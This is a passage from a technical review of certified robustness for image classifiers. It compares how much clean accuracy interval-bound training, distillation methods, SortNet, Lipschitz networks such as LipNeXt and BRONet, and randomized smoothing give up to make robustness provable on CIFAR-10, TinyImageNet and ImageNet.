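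That comparison mixes two code bases and two sets of teachers, so *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also reports a rerun in which both methods used the same teacher, training pipeline, settings and verifier. Each cell below gives clean and certified accuracy.

| Setting | CC-Dist, original | CC-Dist, rerun | AD-CERT, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 81.04 / 59.80 | 79.21 / 65.20 |
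| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 53.49 / 35.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 43.79 / 23.57 | 41.38 / 27.68 |

CC-Dist kept nearly all its clean accuracy in the rerun but lost more than 4 points of certified accuracy at the two smaller radii. The rerun used settings that suited AD-CERT, and the paper acknowledges that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. The original results are unlikely to be due to chance, because De Palma's six runs at 2/255 averaged 64.43% certified accuracy (95% confidence interval ±0.24 points). But CC-Dist's low certifiability cost seems to depend on careful tuning.

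The same paper also reports results for networks trained with each kind of distillation but no interval loss, which allows another version of the α experiment. At 2/255, clean accuracy was 88.64% with AD-CERT's distillation alone and 79.21% with the interval loss added, a drop of 9.4 points. For CC-Dist, it fell from 89.52% to 81.04%, or 8.5 points. With the same teacher at 8/255, the drops were 23.6 and 24.6 points. If the other settings stayed the same, adding interval bounds lowers accuracy about as much with a teacher as without one.

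Distillation also helps the adversarially trained baseline, which gains 0.85 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 when trained to match a teacher's features. If both the certified network and the baseline are distilled, the certifiability cost at this radius falls by only about half of CC-Dist's 1.8-point gain.

### How far the cost has fallen

The next table shows the certifiability cost for IBP, MTL-IBP and CC-Dist. The adversarially trained baseline is CTBench's PGD network for IBP and MTL-IBP, and De Palma's teacher for CC-Dist. Certified accuracy is in brackets.

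| Setting | IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 21.2 (55.99) | 9.9 (64.41) | 6.7 (64.60) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 20.0 (19.82) | 10.8 (27.73) | 3.4 (27.88) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30.2 (35.28) | 24.4 (35.41) | 23.0 (35.52) |

Better training has removed 68% of IBP's certifiability cost on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 83% on TinyImageNet, but only 24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Certified accuracy rose at every step, so none of these networks traded it for clean accuracy. The choice of baseline makes little difference, since CC-Dist's costs measured against CTBench's PGD networks would be 7.1, 3.0 and 23.6 points, respectively.

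Distillation accounts for only part of the last step. De Palma also trained MTL-IBP without a teacher, averaging 79.87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 41.20% on TinyImageNet. Measured against De Palma's teachers, these networks had costs of 8.4 and 6.0 points, which distillation reduced to 6.5 and 3.3. Most of the fall from 10.8 to 3.3 points on TinyImageNet therefore came from differences in tuning and implementation rather than distillation. De Palma's MTL-IBP networks had 1.4 points less certified accuracy on that dataset than CTBench's, so part of the fall before distillation came from a different balance between accuracy and proofs.

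The accuracy loss can be large even at a small radius. On ImageNet64, also at 1/255, De Palma's teacher has 40.30% clean accuracy and the CC-Dist student 28.17%. The 12.1-point difference is 30% of the teacher's accuracy, compared with 7% on TinyImageNet. Limited computing time may explain some of this loss. In their 2023 ImageNet64 experiments, De Palma and colleagues could run branch and bound only on networks with an α of at least 0.05, and they suspected that lower values would have given a better balance.

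At 8/255, even the small improvement from distillation is uncertain. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports three runs of each method on the same code base. MTL-IBP averaged 53.54% clean accuracy, CC-Dist 53.73% and AD-CERT 53.76%, but results varied between runs by more than these differences. AD-CERT did almost as well with a teacher that had no adversarial training, reaching 53.31% clean accuracy instead of 53.69%.

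De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius, because SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs, has a higher certified accuracy. But SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.84%, about the same as that of the best certified CNN7s, so it doesn't show that a different architecture would remove the loss of clean accuracy.

### What equal tuning changes

These comparisons are fair only if each method is well tuned, and the older methods often weren't. Kaulen and colleagues gave every method the same search budget and tuned all its settings together, including the learning rate, the optimizer, the attack and the radius used in training. To save time, they scored candidates with fast incomplete verifiers and ran a complete verifier only on the most promising networks. For each method, this produced a Pareto front, a set of networks in which none beats another on both clean and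 certified accuracy.

The table compares one network from each front with CTBench's network for the same method. The first two numeric columns give clean and certified accuracy. Both costs are relative to CTBench's PGD networks.

| Setting | Method | CTBench | Retuned | Cost, CTBench | Cost, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
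| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 20.0 | 14.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 | 18.3 | 16.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
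| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.5 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 24.4 | 24.5 |

CROWN-IBP improved most. At 2/255, its clean accuracy rose by almost 9 points and its certified accuracy by almost 4. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of both older methods' gains to the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures. The original versions gradually shifted weight from this loss to the interval loss, but later work dropped the transition as unnecessary. In the retuned networks, the ordinary loss still had some weight at the end of training.

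Once IBP is tuned properly, later methods improve on it less than they seemed to. With retuned IBP as the starting point, CC-Dist removes 66% of the certifiability cost on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 77% on TinyImageNet and only 17% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 8/255, the gap in clean accuracy between IBP and MTL-IBP shrinks from 5.8 points to 3.2, and all four methods in the search contribute to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

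The fronts also show how the certifiability cost depends on the number of proofs a user wants. At 2/255, one retuned SABR network has 79.90% clean and 64.49% certified accuracy. Another has 2.1 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points less certified accuracy. Gaining a further 1.1 points of clean accuracy lowers certified accuracy by another 4.1 points. A certifiability cost of about 7 points is therefore close to the lowest SABR can reach at this radius, unless the user accepts far fewer proofs.

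At 8/255, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy is more gradual. Retuned IBP networks range from 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy to 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified. Across that range, certified accuracy falls by about a fifth, and the certifiability cost falls from 27.7 to 16.5 points. The comparison favors IBP because its retuned networks trained partly on unaltered images and the PGD baseline didn't. Adding unaltered images to adversarial training also raises clean accuracy, so a baseline trained that way would probably show a larger cost.

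SABR's best settings help explain why small radii have gained more. In the retuned networks, the small box's radius was 1% to 3% of the full radius on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.1% to 0.2% on TinyImageNet, but 31% to 50% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. So at the small radii SABR is close to adversarial training, and a little interval loss is enough to make many pictures provable, while at 8/255 interval bounds still dominate the training.

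Tuning on the test images probably makes all these networks look somewhat better than they are. Kaulen and colleagues blame this practice for the drop they saw when they tuned on held-out training images instead, but they held out a fifth of the training set. Unless they retrained the final networks on the full training set, some of the drop comes from having less training data.

The search also trained each candidate only once, so a network could reach the front through a lucky random seed. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds, some turned out worse than others on both measures. The standard deviations were at most about half a point, which is too small to explain CROWN-IBP's gain but large enough to make the differences between the newest methods uncertain.

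Inflated clean accuracy makes the certifiability cost look too small, and poor tuning makes it look too large. Poor tuning mattered most for the older methods, so the published figures overstate how much the cost has fallen. The lowest costs could still fall further, because Kaulen and colleagues didn't retune CC-Dist or AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, their retuned SABR network has a cost of 4.7 points without a teacher, compared with 3.0 for CC-Dist measured against the same baseline. Tuning a distillation method just as thoroughly might bring the cost on TinyImageNet close to zero, but the results at 8/255 don't suggest a comparable gain.

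## Do other kinds of proof cost less accuracy?

Except for SortNet, all the certified networks measured so far are ReLU networks whose proofs rely on bounds for individual neurons. The accuracy loss could come from requiring any proof at all, or only from using this kind. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant help distinguish these explanations because their proofs don't need a separate verifier.

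### Proof from a known Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most its scores can change per unit of change in the picture. For a network with a known L, the top label's lead over the runner-up gives a distance within which the label can't change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the rule as

certified radius = lead / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

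and p is the norm that limits the attacker. The factor 2^(1/q) is 2 for the per-pixel limit (p = ∞) and √2 for the ℓ2 limit. Under the per-pixel limit, a change of size ε can lower the top score by Lε and raise the runner-up by Lε at the same time, which takes 2Lε off the lead. Under the ℓ2 limit, all the scores together can move only a straight-line distance of Lε. The lead then shrinks fastest when the two scores move by Lε/√2 each, for a total of √2·Lε.

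Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. A standard ResNet-56 gives the top label a lead of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 can erase it. The other network, with Lipschitz constant L = 1, has a lead of only about 0.34, but no ℓ2 change below 0.34/√2 = 0.24 can alter its label. Proving this takes one pass through the network and one division.

L is hard to determine. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but for an ordinary network it is far too high to be useful. Designers therefore restrict each layer to a constant of 1. For the ℓ2 norm, they often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve distances.

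Orthogonal layers avoid the looseness of interval arithmetic. For the earlier two-layer network, which adds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to get 2x₁, IBP's output range was twice as wide as it should have been. In the ℓ2 norm, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and their product is 2, the exact constant of 2x₁. The bound also stays exact through any number of orthogonal layers.

The proof fails if the program underestimates L, because the certified radius is then too large. One common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a published certifier that classified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST pictures at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

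### SortNet under the per-pixel limit

For the per-pixel limit, a constant of 1 means that the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that this severely limits ordinary layers. Suppose a network must detect whether at least one of d inputs is on, where each input is 0 or 1. Any two different settings of the inputs are a distance of 1 apart, so some classifier can be certified at radius 1/2. But if the d absolute weights add up to at most 1, at least one is no larger than 1/d, and switching on that input hardly changes the sum.

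The theorem covers networks of any depth built from such layers and ordinary activation functions. For some sets of examples from this task, none of these networks can achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d). With d = 3,072 inputs, as on CIFAR-10, this limit would be about 0.04/255.

SortNet avoids the problem by having each neuron shift its inputs, take their absolute values and sort them from largest to smallest. The neuron outputs a weighted sum of these values, with a weight of 1 − ρ for the largest, (1 − ρ)ρ for the next, (1 − ρ)ρ² for the one after that and so on, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The weights never add up to more than 1, but a single large input can still dominate the output. To avoid sorting during training, Zhang and colleagues drop each input with probability ρ and take the largest of the rest, which gives the same result on average.

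The table compares SortNet with two of CTBench's certified networks. Each network cell gives clean and certified accuracy, and the last two columns subtract clean accuracy from that of CTBench's PGD network.

| Setting | SortNet | MTL-IBP | IBP | Cost, SortNet | Cost, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 23.87 | 24.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 20.95 | 9.85 |
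| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 21.09 | 10.81 |

At 8/255, SortNet loses about as much clean accuracy to provability as MTL-IBP, but it has proofs for 5 percentage points more of the test pictures. Retuned IBP networks gained about 1.6 points of clean accuracy for each point of certified accuracy they gave up at this radius. If SortNet could trade away its 5 extra points at the same rate, it would gain 8 points of clean accuracy, and its loss to provability would fall to about 16 points. This is only a guess, because the rate comes from a different architecture.

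At the two smaller radii, SortNet performs about as well as plain IBP and loses roughly twice as much clean accuracy as MTL-IBP. The SortNets in those two rows have a small ReLU network on top, which Zhang and colleagues certify with interval arithmetic. A better verifier wouldn't help much, since SortNet's accuracy at 2/255 under a 100-step PGD attack is 57.83%, less than a point above its certified accuracy. MTL-IBP does better at that radius because branch and bound can verify a network trained with very little interval loss.

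SortNet also has no convolutions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it has six fully connected layers, which usually work less well on photographs than convolutional layers like CNN7's. An adversarially trained network without convolutions would probably also be less accurate than CNN7, so some of SortNet's 24-point accuracy loss is due to its architecture rather than to the proof. Zhang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions as future work.

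### Smaller losses under the ℓ2 limit

Lipschitz networks do best under the ℓ2 limit, and most papers on CIFAR-10 report results at a radius of 36/255. Within that radius, an attacker can change one pixel value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values by 0.65 steps each.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the most accurate of these networks. A LipNeXt block mixes the colour and feature channels with orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one pixel, and takes the absolute value of some of the results. The shifts replace convolutions, because a convolution that works on one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture, with or without flipping its sign. The table compares LipNeXt with three earlier Lipschitz networks, LOT, AOL and BRONet.

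| Network | Parameters, millions | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 36.3 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated pictures | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other certified networks, so we can't calculate by subtraction how much accuracy it loses to provability. Its total loss relative to a standard network is an upper limit, unless adversarial training raises clean accuracy. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt is 6.3 points below CTBench's standard CNN7 and 10.2 points below the standard WideResNet that Raghunathan and colleagues trained. If adversarial training at 36/255 lowers accuracy about as much as it does on CNN7 at a per-pixel radius of 2/255 (2.6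 points), provability accounts for roughly 4 to 8 points of the loss.

Bounding ReLU networks lowered accuracy much more at the same ℓ2 radius. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that their best method based on convex relaxations was 25 points less accurate than adversarial training. LipNeXt's size and more recent training methods explain some of the difference between its result and theirs. But even LOT, an 18-million-parameter network from 2022, is only 18 points below the standard WideResNet, and those 18 points include any accuracy lost to robustness itself. So a large part of the 25-point gap seems to come from the relaxations rather than from requiring a proof.

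When trained with extra generated images, the largest LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the standard CNN7. Standard and adversarially trained networks also gain accuracy from extra data, so this result doesn't mean that making a network certifiable improves its accuracy.

The losses are also low because the perturbation is small. The largest per-pixel box that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 has a radius of 0.65/255. To cover a box of radius 2/255, an ℓ2 proof has to reach the box's corners, which are 111/255 from its center. At the slightly smaller ℓ2 radius of 108/255, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt is certified on 43.3% of pictures, while the ReLU network trained with MTL-IBP is certified on 64.41% for the full 2/255 box. Anyone who needs per-pixel proofs is therefore still better off with the ReLU network.

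BRONet can be compared directly with an adversarially trained network, though under a per-pixel limit, which BRONet wasn't designed for. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that BRONet keeps 68.8% accuracy under per-pixel attacks at 2/255. MTL-IBP keeps 67.69%, and its clean accuracy is 2.8 points lower than BRONet's. CTBench's adversarially trained PGD network is 7 points more accurate than BRONet on clean pictures and 3.6 points more accurate under attack, although the attacks may differ in strength. At 8/255, BRONet's accuracy under attack drops to 21.0%.

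Larger datasets remain difficult. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Another, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. Standard ImageNet classifiers passed 75% about a decade ago, so the total loss in clean accuracy is at least 18 points at the smaller radius and 34 at the larger. Making the network larger still helps. On a 400-class subset at radius 1, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

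Lipschitz networks also can't use standard transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Is the loss function to blame?

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't restrict a classifier's accuracy. Any ordinary network has a finite constant L, and dividing its scores by L gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same predictions. This rescaling alone doesn't make robustness easier to prove, because the top score's lead over the others shrinks by the same factor.

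Their second argument also covers the proofs. Any two-class classifier can be rewritten as a function whose sign gives the class and whose size at each picture is the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. This function can't change by more than the distance the picture moves, so its constant is 1. Its size is also exactly the radius within which the label stays the same. Every two-class classifier, including an adversarially trained one, therefore has a counterpart that makes the same predictions and whose ℓ2 robustness can be fully proved, so in principle robustness can be made provable without losing accuracy.

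Béthune and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of Lipschitz networks in practice to the training loss. Cross-entropy has a temperature τ, which multiplies the scores before the loss is computed and which most software sets to 1. τ matters little for an ordinary network, which can learn to make its scores arbitrarily large, but a Lipschitz network can't do this. Suppose one picture is on the correct side of the boundary by 0.3 and another is on the wrong side by 0.3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is then e^(−0.3τ) times as large for the correct picture as for the wrong one. At τ = 1 this ratio is 74%, so much of the training goes toward increasing the margins of pictures that are already classified correctly. At τ = 20 it is 0.25%, and training concentrates on the mistakes.

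A high temperature favours clean accuracy, and a low one favours large certified radii. With a well-chosen loss setting, a Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another fitted random labels on 99.96% of CIFAR-100 images, so the Lipschitz constraint still allowed a very complicated decision boundary.

The 88.2% is higher than the clean accuracy of any LipNeXt trained without generated pictures, which supports the claim that Lipschitz networks can be accurate. But the accuracy lost to provability depends on whether a network can be accurate and provably robust at once, and Béthune and colleagues found that tuning the loss improves one at the expense of the other. Changing the network can improve both. When Hu and colleagues doubled LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels and kept the same kind of loss, clean accuracy rose by 3.5 points and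 certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 2.0 points. The narrower network was evidently too small to reach the best trade-off.

The BRONet paper similarly concludes, from its own theory and experiments, that limited capacity prevents Lipschitz networks from learning large leads. This is compatible with the argument about distance functions, which shows that a suitable function exists but not that a network of practical size can represent it or that training will find it. Brau and colleagues add that theorems on whether Lipschitz networks can approximate every Lipschitz function cover only a single output score, and that the question is open for several scores.

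### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The formula holds for almost any classifier, so smoothing doesn't constrain the network, and the accuracy loss comes mainly from the noise, which hides detail that the classifier needs. Larger radii generally require more noise. The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates p_A and p_B from a sample. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, using thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network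 per picture. Under the per-pixel limit, smoothing works only for small radii. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that the largest useful radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values.
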